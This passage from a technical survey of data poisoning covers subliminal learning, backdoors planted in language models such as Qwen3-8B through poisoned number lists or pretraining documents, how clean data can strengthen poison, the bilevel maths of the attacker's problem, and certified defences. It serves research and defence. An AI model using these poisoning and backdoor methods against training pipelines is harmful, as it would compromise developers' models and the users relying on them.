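so the student does not move away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. This argument fails if the student starts far from the teacher's weights. It also does not fully explain experiments in which the teacher has the student's own weights and gets its trait from an instruction.

An attacker can easily meet the requirement when the victim fine-tunes a public model, because anyone can download the starting weights, but it would be very hard to meet if the victim trains a new model from an unknown seed.

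Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Clarke and colleagues also saw subliminal learning when they trained all the weights, but in most of those runs it disappeared later in training.

### Clean data can strengthen the poison

In the simple picture with weights w and v, clean data either has no effect on the backdoor or weakens it. Clarke and colleagues found cases where the attack worked only with clean data. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy answered 72.0%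 of prompts from Michael in German and none from anyone else.

Longer training cannot explain this, because training on the poison alone for the same number of steps had no effect. The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to label images of the digits 0 to 4 as sevens when they had a white patch in one corner. With 500 such images, the network labelled 9.8% of patched fives, sixes, eights and nines as sevens. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, averaged over 20 runs.

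The network learned from the clean images that the patch, rather than the shape of the digit, went with the label "seven". It did not learn this from correctly labelled images of the other digits, and adding 9,000 of those lowered the rate to 6.2%.

Clarke and colleagues offer a regression model as a possible explanation. It has one feature for the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and one for the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that appears after the trigger is

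L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)].

Here a measures how strongly a penalty on large weights discourages the model from using the task, c measures the same for the trigger, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. Because a trigger is a small part of the input, the model needs a larger weight to use it, so c is much larger than a.

With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, because the model attributes the trait to the task. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 76%. With only 100 poisoned examples, L stays below about 6% however many clean ones are added, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

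This regression is strongly convex, so the strange effect of clean data can arise even when training has only one possible outcome. The regression does not account for another result, which is harder to reconcile with convex training. In the German experiment with Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller language model, the backdoor appeared when Clarke and colleagues used the optimiser AdamW, but never when they used plain stochastic gradient descent. Either stochastic gradient descent had not finished converging, or the two optimisers reached different solutions.

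The success rate can rise and then fall as the poisoned share increases. In datasets of 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned (a poisoning ratio of 43%) and fell to zero when every list was poisoned. An attacker could also supply the contrasting examples, so a larger budget need not weaken the attack. But a developer who tests a suspicious dataset separately from the rest of the training data could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

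Contrast between examples with and without the trigger may also have contributed to the earlier fine-tuning results. For every poisoned example in their tests on Llama, Souly and colleagues included a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. Pallakonda and colleagues found that clean examples kept their backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 models with the backdoor uploaded credentials on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when there were fewer.

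### What a constant number would predict

If the number of documents needed stays constant, larger training sets make the attack easier, because the attacker has more places to insert the same amount of poison. Researchers could also measure the threshold on a small model and use it to predict the result on a large one. The prediction would apply only to the kind of response and poisoned document tested, since 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish but not to make them produce a shell command after post-training.

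The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models now in use. Hu and colleagues found higher success rates on larger models and expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but they trained nothing larger than 4 billion parameters. They also did not test commands that adapt to the user's system, or the extra training on high-quality data that many developers now add after pretraining. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, so it is unknown whether ordinary web text provides the kind of contrast that strengthened their poison.

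Souly and colleagues did not test any number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, the range where the random seed is most likely to decide the result. Their attack failed with 100 documents, but that result applies only to the documents they used. Better poison might succeed with fewer documents, and ruling that out would require a certificate, which is a proof that covers every possible set of poisoned documents of that size.

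## Stating the attacker's problem when training has many possible outcomes

The amount of poison an attack needs depends on what "the model trained on this data" means. The bilevel problem defines this as the weights with the lowest training loss. That definition does not determine which model the victim gets if several sets of weights tie for the lowest loss, or if training stops at other weights. The same gap arises in other problems with a leader (here the attacker) and a follower (the victim), and optimisation researchers have proposed several ways to fill it.

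### Four versions of the problem

Let S(D_p) be the set of weights that training might return after the attacker adds the poison D_p. Let L_adv be the adversarial loss, which is low when the attack succeeds. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, describe the two standard versions. In the optimistic version, the victim ends with the weights in S(D_p) that are best for the attacker. In the pessimistic version, the victim ends with the worst ones for the attacker:

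optimistic: min over D_p of [min over w ∈ S(D_p) of L_adv(w)]

pessimistic: min over D_p of [max over w ∈ S(D_p) of L_adv(w)]

One can instead model training as a selection map φ, a fixed function that returns the weights φ(D_p, s) for the poison D_p and the seed s. An attacker who knows the seed chooses D_p to minimise L_adv(φ(D_p, s)). Without the seed, the attacker can predict only a distribution over trained models, and can choose D_p to minimise the average loss or maximise the probability of success.

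The first two versions also require choosing S(D_p), which might contain only global minima or all local minima. The table applies each version to the one-weight loss with two minima from the first section, again with u = 10 and an attacker who wants w to be negative.

| What "the trained model" means | Poison needed |
|---|---|
| Global minimum, best for the attacker | None |
| Global minimum, worst for the attacker | Any amount above 0% |
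| Local minimum, best for the attacker | None |
| Local minimum, worst for the attacker | More than 3.85% |
| Gradient flow from a known start w₀ below 0 | None |
| Gradient flow from a known w₀ between 0 and 0.577 | More than (w₀ − w₀³)/10 |
| Gradient flow from a known w₀ above 0.577 | More than 3.85% |
| Random start, success in 60% of runs | 2.4% |
| Random start, success in 70% of runs | 3.8% |
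| Random start, success in 95% of runs | More than 3.85% |

When the starting weight w₀ is known, the formula gives the amount of poison that moves the top of the hill to w₀. With a random start, the amount needed also depends on how the attacker measures success. The average final weight is zero on clean data, so any amount of poison is enough to make the average negative, but a 95% chance of success requires more than 3.85% poison.

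Published attacks solve different versions of the attacker's problem. Gradient canceling solves an optimistic version over stationary points by searching for harmful weights at which poison can make the gradient zero. The sharpness-aware attack approximates a pessimistic version. Metagradient attacks use the selection map for one seed, while *MetaPoison* averages over seeds. A developer who wants protection under every seed has to assume the optimistic version, because the victim's seed may be the best one for the attacker.

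Allowing all stationary points can change the solution. In an example from *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (2026), the leader chooses x to minimise (x − 2)² + y², and the follower chooses y. If the follower's gradient only has to be zero, the leader can choose x = 2 and get y = 0, for a loss of zero, even though y = 0 is not a minimum of the follower's loss when x = 2. At the true solutions, x is 1.5, y is about ±1.22 and the leader's loss is 1.75.

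The pessimistic problem may have no best solution. *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) discusses a leader who minimises x² + y² while the follower minimises −xy with y between 0 and 1. The follower chooses y = 0 if x is negative and y = 1 if x is positive, and is indifferent if x is zero. An optimistic leader picks x = 0 and expects a loss of zero. A pessimistic leader expects a loss of 1 there and does better with a slightly negative x, but another negative x closer to zero would always be better still. Likewise, the second row of the table has no smallest sufficient amount of poison.

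### How hard the literal problem is

In the optimistic version, the value function gives the leader's lowest achievable loss for each choice the leader could make. If the follower's loss is strongly convex and both objectives are smooth, this function is smooth too. Bolte and colleagues prove that without strong convexity, any semi-algebraic function can be the value function of a bilevel problem with polynomial objectives and an unconstrained follower. A semi-algebraic function is one whose graph consists of finitely many pieces defined by polynomial equations and inequalities, and it can have many jumps.

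Confining the follower's variables to a bounded box rules out only some of these functions. The possible value functions are then exactly the semi-algebraic ones that are bounded on every bounded region and take the lower value at a jump, or the upper value in the pessimistic version.

The same class of functions can still arise when the follower's problem is convex and the follower chooses from a bounded, closed, convex semi-algebraic set. The proof replaces every product of variables with a new variable, which makes the follower's objective linear but moves the complexity into the set of permitted values. Convexity alone therefore does not make a bilevel problem manageable. The guarantees for linear classifiers in earlier sections rely on further assumptions, such as strong convexity or a victim that reaches the global minimum.

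Bolte and colleagues also prove that deciding whether the leader can get a loss below a given number c is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even when the problem is defined by two polynomials of degree at most five and a bounded box for the follower. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Researchers widely believe that the two levels differ, but nobody has proved it.

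Their proof starts from the problem of deciding, for a list of positive integers and a range of target numbers, whether the range contains a target that no subset of the list adds up to. The leader picks a target and the follower looks for a subset that reaches it. Checking a proposed target means ruling out every subset. Read literally, the poisoning problem has the same structure, because confirming that poison works means showing that no other set of weights has a lower training loss.

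*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) proves that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both objectives and all constraints are linear and the leader controls a single variable. The proof also covers the pessimistic version.

These are worst-case results. A network's training loss is not an arbitrary polynomial, and the attacker controls only a small part of it, so poisoning a particular network could be much easier. The results still rule out any method that solves every such problem efficiently, unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong.

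Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems*, argue that a leader should not plan for a follower who always finds the global minimum, because that would take unlimited computing power. Allowing any local minimum does not solve the problem, because nobody can list them all and there is no obvious way to pick representative ones. The paper proposes modelling the follower as a particular algorithm run from a particular starting point. An attacker can then check a given set of poisoned data by training once, although finding the best set may still be hard.

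### Training as a fixed function

*Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps* (Arbel and Mairal, 2022) gives conditions under which such a function has a derivative. Its selection map takes the leader's choice and a starting point for the follower, and must return a stationary point of the follower's loss. If the starting point is already stationary, the map must return that point. Gradient flow run for unlimited time meets both requirements if it converges.

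They make three assumptions about the follower's loss:

- It has continuous third derivatives, and near any stationary point the pairs of leader's choices and stationary points form a smooth surface. The dimension of this surface is the number of the leader's variables plus the number of directions in which the Hessian is zero.
- There is a limit on how fast the gradient can change as the follower's variables change.
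- The loss grows without bound far from the origin.

Gradient flow then always converges. If it converges to a local minimum, their Theorem 2 proves that the limit is a differentiable function of the leader's choice, for choices near the current one. If the flow starts at a local minimum, the derivative is the usual hypergradient formula with the Hessian's pseudoinverse in place of its inverse, so the formula also works at flat minima.

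The loss with two minima meets the first assumption as long as ε stays below 3.85%. At 3.85%, the second derivative at w = 0.577 is zero, so the assumption requires the stationary points to form a two-dimensional surface, but they form only the curve εu = w − w³. The loss breaks the second assumption only far from zero, where we could change the loss without affecting these runs.

Theorem 2 applies only in a neighbourhood, which may be small. For example, a run that starts at 0.3 with 1% poison ends at 0.946, where the derivative with respect to ε is about −5.9. From the same start, the final weight jumps from 0.82 to −1.12 as the poison passes 2.73%, whereas linear extrapolation from 1% would put the crossing through zero at about 17%.

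### Two ways for the outcome to jump

At 2.73%, no minimum disappears. The boundary between the two basins moves past the starting point, and the run goes the other way. Jiang and colleagues isolate this effect with the follower's loss

(y − x)⁴ − 2(y − x)².

Changing x shifts the whole curve sideways. Gradient descent from y = 0 ends near y = 1 if x is slightly negative and near y = −1 if x is slightly positive. Both minima move smoothly with x, so the derivative at either one does not capture the jump between them when x changes sign.

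The outcome can also jump because a minimum vanishes, as one does in the poisoning example at 3.85%. In *Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025) rule this out by assuming that the Hessian is invertible at every stationary point for every choice the leader could make. The local minima then form a fixed, though usually unknown, number of smooth branches, and the leader's optimistic problem reduces to finding the best point across all branches.

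Jiang and colleagues show why this assumption is restrictive. Suppose a loss has three stationary points for one choice of x and one for another, as in the poisoning example at 0% and 4%. If the Hessian stayed invertible at every stationary point as x moved from the first choice to the second, each of the three points would trace a smooth curve, and the curves could not meet or end. The loss would then have three stationary points at the second choice too, which contradicts the starting assumption that it has one. Small changes to the loss cannot remove the problem. For semi-algebraic losses, however, adding a tiny random linear term almost surely makes the Hessian invertible at every stationary point, except when x lies in a set of lower dimension than the space of the leader's choices. Most poison sets therefore lie outside this exceptional set, but an attacker who changes the poison gradually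 may have to cross it.

Training also slows down near such a threshold. With 3.9% poison, slightly above the 3.85% threshold, a weight that starts at 1 takes about 31 units of time to reach zero, because the loss is almost flat where the minimum used to be. A victim who stops training after 20 units would still have a positive weight, so the threshold applies only when training is long.

Averaging over starting points smooths out the first kind of jump. In the example, the success rate is the probability that the start lies to the left of the hilltop h, so its derivative is

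p(h) · u/(1 − 3h²),

where p is the probability density of starting weights. On clean data this comes to about 4 points of success for each 1% of poison. The position of the minima does not enter the formula at all. Averaging does not smooth out the second kind of jump, because all starts above 0.577 switch together when the right minimum vanishes.

Jiang and colleagues instead average over small random changes to the leader's choice. If F(x) is the leader's loss after the follower responds to x, and z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, the gradient of the averaged loss is

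(1/ξ) · E[z · F(x + ξz)],

where ξ sets the size of the changes. An attacker could estimate this by retraining on slightly different poison sets, without any hypergradient. For the run that starts at 0.3, with 2% poison and ξ = 0.5%, the gradient of the averaged final weight is about −60, compared with −7.6 for the derivative at the minimum. The larger figure reflects the nearby jump. With thousands of poisoned pixels instead of one number, a usable estimate would take a great many training runs.

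### When the minima form a valley

Large networks often have connected sets of minima rather than isolated ones. Arbel and Mairal illustrate this with a loss shaped like a Mexican hat, whose minima form a ring. Slightly deforming the loss can turn some of these minima into saddle points, and gradient flow then moves far away from them.

We can build a case of this kind by giving the model a second weight and using the clean loss (w₁² + w₂² − 1)²/4. The attacker wants w₁ to be negative, and each poisoned example again adds a loss of 10w₁. Without poison, every point on the circle of radius 1 is a minimum. With any poison, the only minimum has a negative w₁, and almost every run eventually converges to it. Any poisoned fraction above zero is therefore enough, whereas the threshold with one weight was 3.85%.

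With 1% poison, a run that clean training would leave 10 degrees from the rightmost point takes about 24 units of time to slide to w₁ = 0, and with 0.1% poison it takes about ten times as long. Real training may stop well before then, and poison in a real network may not push in a direction that helps the attacker along the whole valley.

In *Select-then-differentiate*, Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) analyse the optimistic version when the follower's minima form one connected smooth set for every choice the leader makes. They prove that the value function has a continuous derivative wherever the leader has a single favourite point in this set. If two points tie, a small change in the leader's choice can switch which one the leader prefers and put a kink in the value function. The tilted ring does not meet their conditions, because the poison leaves a saddle point on the right.

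Their method samples many solutions, keeps the best one for the leader and differentiates at that solution. The bound on its squared error contains a term of order N^(−1/k) for N samples and a k-dimensional set of minima. With k = 100, halving this term takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many samples. A simplified version of the method still improved the choice of training data for language models. The optimistic version of the problem suits a developer who can choose which trained model to keep, but a poisoning attacker normally can't make that choice.

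### How the starting point selects a solution

When a valley contains many equally good solutions, the training algorithm determines which one is reached. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of simulating the follower. A cold start retrains from the same initial weights after every change to the leader's choice, while a warm start continues from the latest weights. The two are equivalent if the follower's loss is strongly convex and each round of training runs to convergence.

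The cold-start analysis covers convex quadratic training losses, which may have many minimisers. On these losses, gradient descent reaches the minimiser closest to its starting weights. The attacker's search likewise ends at the optimal choice closest to where it began, provided that the attacker's objective is also a convex quadratic function of the weights, the hypergradients are exact, and training always starts from zero weights.

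Their experiments are on dataset distillation, which closely resembles poisoning, although the goal is to help the model. The leader designs a few synthetic training examples so that a model trained on them does well on the original data. The table gives accuracy on that data.

| Method | MNIST, 1 example | MNIST, 10 examples | CIFAR-10, 1 example | CIFAR-10, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% | 89.1% | 17.6% | 46.9% |
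| Warm start | 90.8% | 97.5% | 50.3% | 59.8% |
| Warm start, then retraining from scratch | 12.9% | 17.1% | 10.2% | 8.9% |

The warm-started model did well because it had trained on every earlier version of the synthetic examples and retained what it learned from them. A new model trained on only the final version had an accuracy close to chance.

An attacker who keeps updating one simulated victim, as the 2022 attack by Lu, Kamath and Yu does, could be misled in the same way. In the example with two isolated minima, suppose the attacker raises the poison to 4% and then cuts it to 1%. The simulated weight moves to the left minimum and stays there, so 1% seems to be enough. But a real victim trained from 0.5 with 1% poison ends at 0.946 instead. The metagradient attack avoids this error by training a new model in every round.

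### A distribution over trained models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the dataset. It defines an example's influence as the difference that including the example makes to the distribution of some measurement, such as the loss on a test image. This difference can be measured as the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

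These measures can give different results. In a small regression task, removing one training example changed the average prediction most, while removing another left the average nearly unchanged but made predictions vary much more between runs. An attack might also increase this variation without changing the average much, and anyone who compares only average results would miss it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove, without assuming a convex loss, that influence functions can describe small changes to this distribution. Their Theorem 2 covers runs of stochastic gradient descent that use suitably shrinking steps and converge to local minima. In these runs, the derivative of the final weights with respect to one example's importance converges to the influence-function formula, plus a possible component along flat directions. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that the example's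 gradient at the minima has no component in a flat direction. The poison in the ring example violates this condition at most points on the ring.

Their Theorem 3 assumes that the final weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, with density proportional to exp(−β · loss), where a larger β means less noise in training. Suppose the importance of one training example changes slightly. As β grows, the best small, smooth correction becomes shifting every sampled model by the influence-function formula. The theorem requires this example to have the same loss at every global minimum. In the one-weight case, each poisoned example has a loss of −10 at the left minimum and +10 at the right one. The poison mainly moves probability from one minimum to the other, which a small shift in each model cannot reproduce.

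An attacker who is unsure of the seed may care most about the runs where the attack does worst. *Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) approximates the pessimistic problem by averaging over the worst small share of outcomes from a similar distribution. In the one-weight example with random starts and no training noise, the worst 10% of runs all end at the right minimum until the poison exceeds 3.85%, so this average gives the same threshold as the pessimistic version over local minima.

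With 2% poison, the probability that w is negative is 58% for gradient flow from random starts, but about 97% under a Boltzmann distribution with β = 10, because noise lets runs cross the hill and they spend most of their time around the lower minimum. As β grows and the noise shrinks, the distribution concentrates on the global minimum, and any amount of poison is eventually enough. But runs with very little noise take extremely long to cross the hill, so if the victim trains for a limited time, the probability may be much closer to 58%.

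## Proofs that a neural network withstands poisoning

A certificate proves that no poison within a stated budget can change a given result. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose classification no poison within that budget can change.

A certificate for a neural network has to cover every dataset the attacker is allowed to produce and specify which possible training outcomes it applies to. The known proofs get around non-convexity by replacing the network with a convex model, assuming that the data are easy to separate, fixing the random seed, or counting every network trained on any poisoned data as compromised.

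### Very wide networks as kernel machines

In a very wide network, each weight changes so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of the weights. What the network learns then depends only on the labels and the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two examples i and j respond to changes in the weights:

Q_ij = E[⟨∇f(x_i), ∇f(x_j)⟩].

Here f is the network's output, the gradients are taken with respect to the weights, and E is the average over random initial weights. With the hinge loss and a penalty on the last layer, an infinitely wide network learns the same classifier as a support vector machine (SVM) that compares examples using Q. For labels y_i = ±1, the SVM finds numbers α_i between 0 and a constant C that minimise

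½ Σᵢ Σⱼ y_i y_j α_i α_j Q_ij − Σᵢ α_i.

It then classifies a test example t by the sign of Σᵢ y_i α_i Q_ti.

This problem is convex, so a finite list of equations and inequalities describes its solutions exactly. The attacker's bilevel problem becomes a single problem, with that list in place of the training run. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, use this to find the worst way to flip a limited number of labels. They write the problem as an integer program, in which some variables can take only whole-number values. The products of labels and α's can be expressed exactly by linear inequalities. For z = αy, these are

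−α ≤ z ≤ α and α − C(1 − y) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + y) − α.

z must equal α when y is 1 and −α when y is −1. A solver then looks for the labels that push the test example's score furthest towards the other class. If the score keeps its sign, no permitted set of flips can change the prediction. Otherwise, the solver has found a set that does.

The method was tested on graph neural networks, which classify linked items. One dataset contained machine-learning papers linked by citations, with two topics and 20 labelled papers. When an attacker could flip one label (5%), the certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, a network that passes information along citations, and 22.7% for an ordinary network that ignores them. With four flipped labels, an attacker could change any single prediction made by any network tested. Because the method is exact, these low figures are not the result of a loose proof.

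The integer program has three binary variables per labelled example, and in the worst case the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Sabanayagam and colleagues put the practical limit at graphs of a few thousand items, of which only a few dozen are labelled.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used the same approach for attackers who change features instead of labels. Changing features also changes the kernel, so the method bounds each kernel entry separately. It may therefore fail to certify a prediction that is safe, but it can give useful guarantees even when the attacker can slightly alter every labelled example.

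In the infinite-width limit, the seed has no effect because all initial weights lead to the same classifier. For a network whose narrowest layer has w neurons, the output differs from the SVM's by at most a multiple of ln w/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Going from a thousand neurons to a million reduces this error bound by a factor of about 16. All published certified accuracies are for the infinite limit, so strictly speaking they describe SVMs. The limit also leaves out changes in a network's features, which in earlier experiments separated the poison from its target when the network was retrained.

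### Learning guarantees under limited corruption

In *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021) use the same kernel to prove that training can succeed despite poisoning. Their network has one hidden layer of m neurons, and stochastic gradient descent trains only that layer. They assume that a linear classifier using the infinitely wide network's features could separate the two classes with margin γ.

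Their theorems cover three kinds of corruption of n training examples, each scaled to length 1:

- The attacker moves individual inputs by up to about γ/√d, where d is the number of features, but the total movement is at most about γ²√n.
- The attacker moves every input, but each by less than about 1/√(md).
- Each label flips at random with a small probability, so that about √n labels are wrong in total.

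The last case covers noise but not an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

For the first kind of corruption, the average error over the training run is at most a constant times

[ln²(√n/4) + ln(24n/δ)] / (√n γ²),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights and the training sample. The attacker knows the clean data but not the victim's random choices. The guarantee therefore holds for most seeds, including ones that nobody has tried.

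However, the bound guarantees little for datasets of ordinary size. The theorem does not give the constant, but suppose it is 1. With 60,000 examples, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 5%, the bound on the error rate is about 14, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only at around 100 million examples. With a margin of 0.5, the largest the assumptions allow, it is about 0.56 for 60,000 examples. The theorem also requires a minimum width of order 1/γ⁸, which means billions of neurons for a margin of 0.1.

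There is an upper limit on width too. In the proof, the effect of moving an input grows with √m, so a wider network tolerates less movement. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000. On clean data, accuracy kept rising with width, but on poisoned data it rose, levelled off and then fell. They did not prove that very wide networks must fail, but if the pattern is general, kernel certificates apply to networks that are unusually easy to poison.

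### Bounding every weight through training

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, analyse networks of ordinary width. Their method, abstract gradient training, keeps an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could have under any permitted poison:

1. Start from the given initial weights, so that each interval is a single point.
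2. For each example in the next batch, calculate bounds on its gradient for all weights in the current intervals, with and without poison.
3. For each weight, add up these bounds, assuming that the attacker has poisoned the n examples that matter most for that weight.
4. Update the intervals using the largest and smallest possible steps, and return to step 2 until training ends.

If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the victim must also limit every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ, so that n inserted examples change each entry of the summed gradient by at most nκ. After training, a prediction is safe if the correct class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class.

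The argument only needs to bound one training step at a time, so it works for non-convex losses. But step 1 uses particular initial weights, and step 2 uses a particular data order, so the certificate covers only one random seed. Starting from intervals wide enough to contain many possible initial weights would probably make the final intervals too wide to be useful.

The intervals can widen quickly even when training is convex. In the one-weight convex model from the first section, the gradient is w − 1 + εu. Suppose εu can be anything from 0 to 0.2 and the step size is 0.1. After T steps from a known start, the weights that training can actually reach span 0.2(1 − 0.9ᵀ), which is never more than 0.2.

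Abstract gradient training updates the lower end of a weight's interval with the gradient from the upper end, and the upper end with the gradient from the lower end. After T steps the interval is 0.2(1.1ᵀ − 1) wide, which is 0.32 after 10 steps and about 23 after 50. In actual training, a high weight has a gradient that pulls it back down, but the method doesn't track how the gradient depends on the weight.

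With many weights, step 3 adds further slack because it allows a different set of poisoned examples for each weight. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

In their largest classification test, they fine-tuned the final part of a small convolutional network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones. The network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a layer of 100 neurons. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing a disease that the network had not seen before. The certified accuracy stayed above the accuracy before fine-tuning until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch. If the attacker could instead change the images by up to 0.02 per pixel, the limit was about 500 scans.

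Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstract Gradient Training* that a certificate with a budget of n examples per batch covers only n in the whole dataset, however many batches there are, since all the poisoned examples might be in the same batch. If the attacker does not know the data order and the poison is spread evenly, a larger total is unlikely to put more than n in any batch. This gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only with high probability. The 2025 paper also replaces the intervals with integer programs, which give tighter bounds but take much longer to solve.

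### Training many networks and taking a vote

Deep partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, avoids analysing training. It divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one network on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restates Levine and Feizi's theorem and extends it to data whose examples depend on each other.

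The part that an example goes into must depend only on the example itself, for instance through a hash function, which turns the example into a number. Adding or removing an example then changes only one part. For label flips, the hash uses only the features, so a flip also changes only one part.

The proof assumes the worst about every network whose part has changed. At most, one poisoned example can take one vote from the winning class and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If n_c networks vote for the winner c, the prediction therefore survives any r changes as long as

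r ≤ ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋.

The term 1[c′ < c] is 1 if c′ has a lower class number than c and 0 otherwise. It is included because ties go to the lower number. The outer brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose that 620 of 1,000 networks vote "bird", 210 vote "aeroplane" and the rest vote for other classes. "Aeroplane" has the lower class number, so the limit is (620 − 211)/2, rounded down to 204. If 205 votes changed from "bird" to "aeroplane", both classes would have 415 votes and "aeroplane" would win the tie.

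Each network must train with a fixed seed so that the networks trained on unpoisoned parts vote the same way with and without the attack. Any seed works, although the choice may affect the size of the lead. The proof holds regardless of how many minima the loss has or which one a poisoned network reaches, because it assumes the attacker controls that network's vote.

The drawback is that each network has little data. When CIFAR-10 is split into 1,000 parts, each network gets 50 labelled images. Even so, this vote has a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 label flips, or about 0.8% of the labels. If the attacker can change only labels, the networks can first learn features from all the images without using labels, which partly makes up for the shortage of labelled images.

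Data with few labels are harder to divide. When one citation graph with seven classes of papers is divided into 281 parts, each part has about four labels. Even with 80 parts, accuracy on clean data falls to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single network. Gosch and colleagues address this by generating extra labels for each part from the few it already has. A flipped label can then corrupt other labels in its part, but it still affects only that part's vote.

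Voting also gave better guarantees than abstract gradient training. When Sosnin and colleagues compared the two on MNIST with flipped labels, their method did not beat a vote over 3,000 networks at any budget. But abstract gradient training usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, and it certifies the network that the developer plans to use.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Voting works as long as most parts contain enough data to train a model that gives the right answer. If n clean examples are enough to classify a particular test input correctly, a dataset of N examples can be divided into about N/n useful parts. An attacker then needs to poison about half of those parts.

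In 2022, Wenxiao Wang and colleagues proposed the lethal dose conjecture, which sets a limit on how many poisoned examples any method can tolerate. As Suya and colleagues describe it, this limit is proportional to N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs. The attacker may add, remove or modify examples. If n is 500 and N is 50,000, the limit is 100 times some constant. If the conjecture is true, voting is optimal up to a constant factor for large datasets, provided that the individual networks learn efficiently.

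The conjecture measures difficulty by how much information the clean data contain about the answer, without reference to the loss surface or the seed. A non-convex loss could matter only indirectly, by affecting how many examples a practical learner needs. The drawback is that n is usually unknown and hard to determine.

The conjecture is about the best possible learner, so an ordinary network may tolerate less poison. Souly and colleagues' language models learned a backdoor from 250 poisoned documents even when the training set was more than 20 times as large. With n fixed, the best learner's tolerance would have grown in proportion to the size of the training set. The comparison is only suggestive, because a backdoor attacker also changes the test input.

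### Loose proofs or weak attacks

The table compares the guarantees. Their budgets are not equivalent, because changing one label out of 20 alters a much larger share of the labels than changing one out of 50,000.

| Method | Model | Budget | Guarantee | Seeds covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit | Infinitely wide APPNP | 1 of 20 labels | 79.1% certified accuracy | All, in the limit |
| Kernel limit | Infinitely wide ordinary network | 1 of 20 labels | 22.7% certified accuracy | All, in the limit |
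| Learning guarantee | One wide hidden layer | About √n random label flips | Error of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithms | All but a share δ |
| Abstract gradient training | Small convolutional network, fine-tuned | About 600 of 6,000 labels per batch | Roughly the accuracy before fine-tuning | One |
| Voting | 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10 | 392 of 50,000 labels | 50% certified accuracy | One per network |

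Suya and colleagues point out a large gap between what certificates guarantee and what attacks achieve. On MNIST, a refined form of voting with 1,200 parts has a certified accuracy of 0% at 1% poison (600 images). Yet with 3% poison, gradient canceling, the best attack they cite, lowered a single network's accuracy only from over 99% to about 90%. On CIFAR-10, a vote over 500 parts certifies nothing beyond 250 changes, or 0.5% of the images. Gradient canceling with 3% poison lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 95.2% to 81.5%.

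These limits follow from counting alone. Once an attacker controls half of the votes, even a unanimous prediction can end in a tie. Certifying any CIFAR-10 prediction against 1,500 changes, or 3% of the training set, would take about 3,000 parts with 17 images each. The proof is about the vote, but the attack was on a single network, so the certificate's failure doesn't show that the single network is fragile.

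Suya and colleagues give two reasons why certified accuracy may understate how well networks withstand attacks that lower overall accuracy. The proof assumes that one poisoned example can control a network's vote, but an attacker who can only add examples may be unable to do this. It also treats each test input separately, as if the attacker could prepare new poison for each one, but a single poisoned dataset has to work against all of them.

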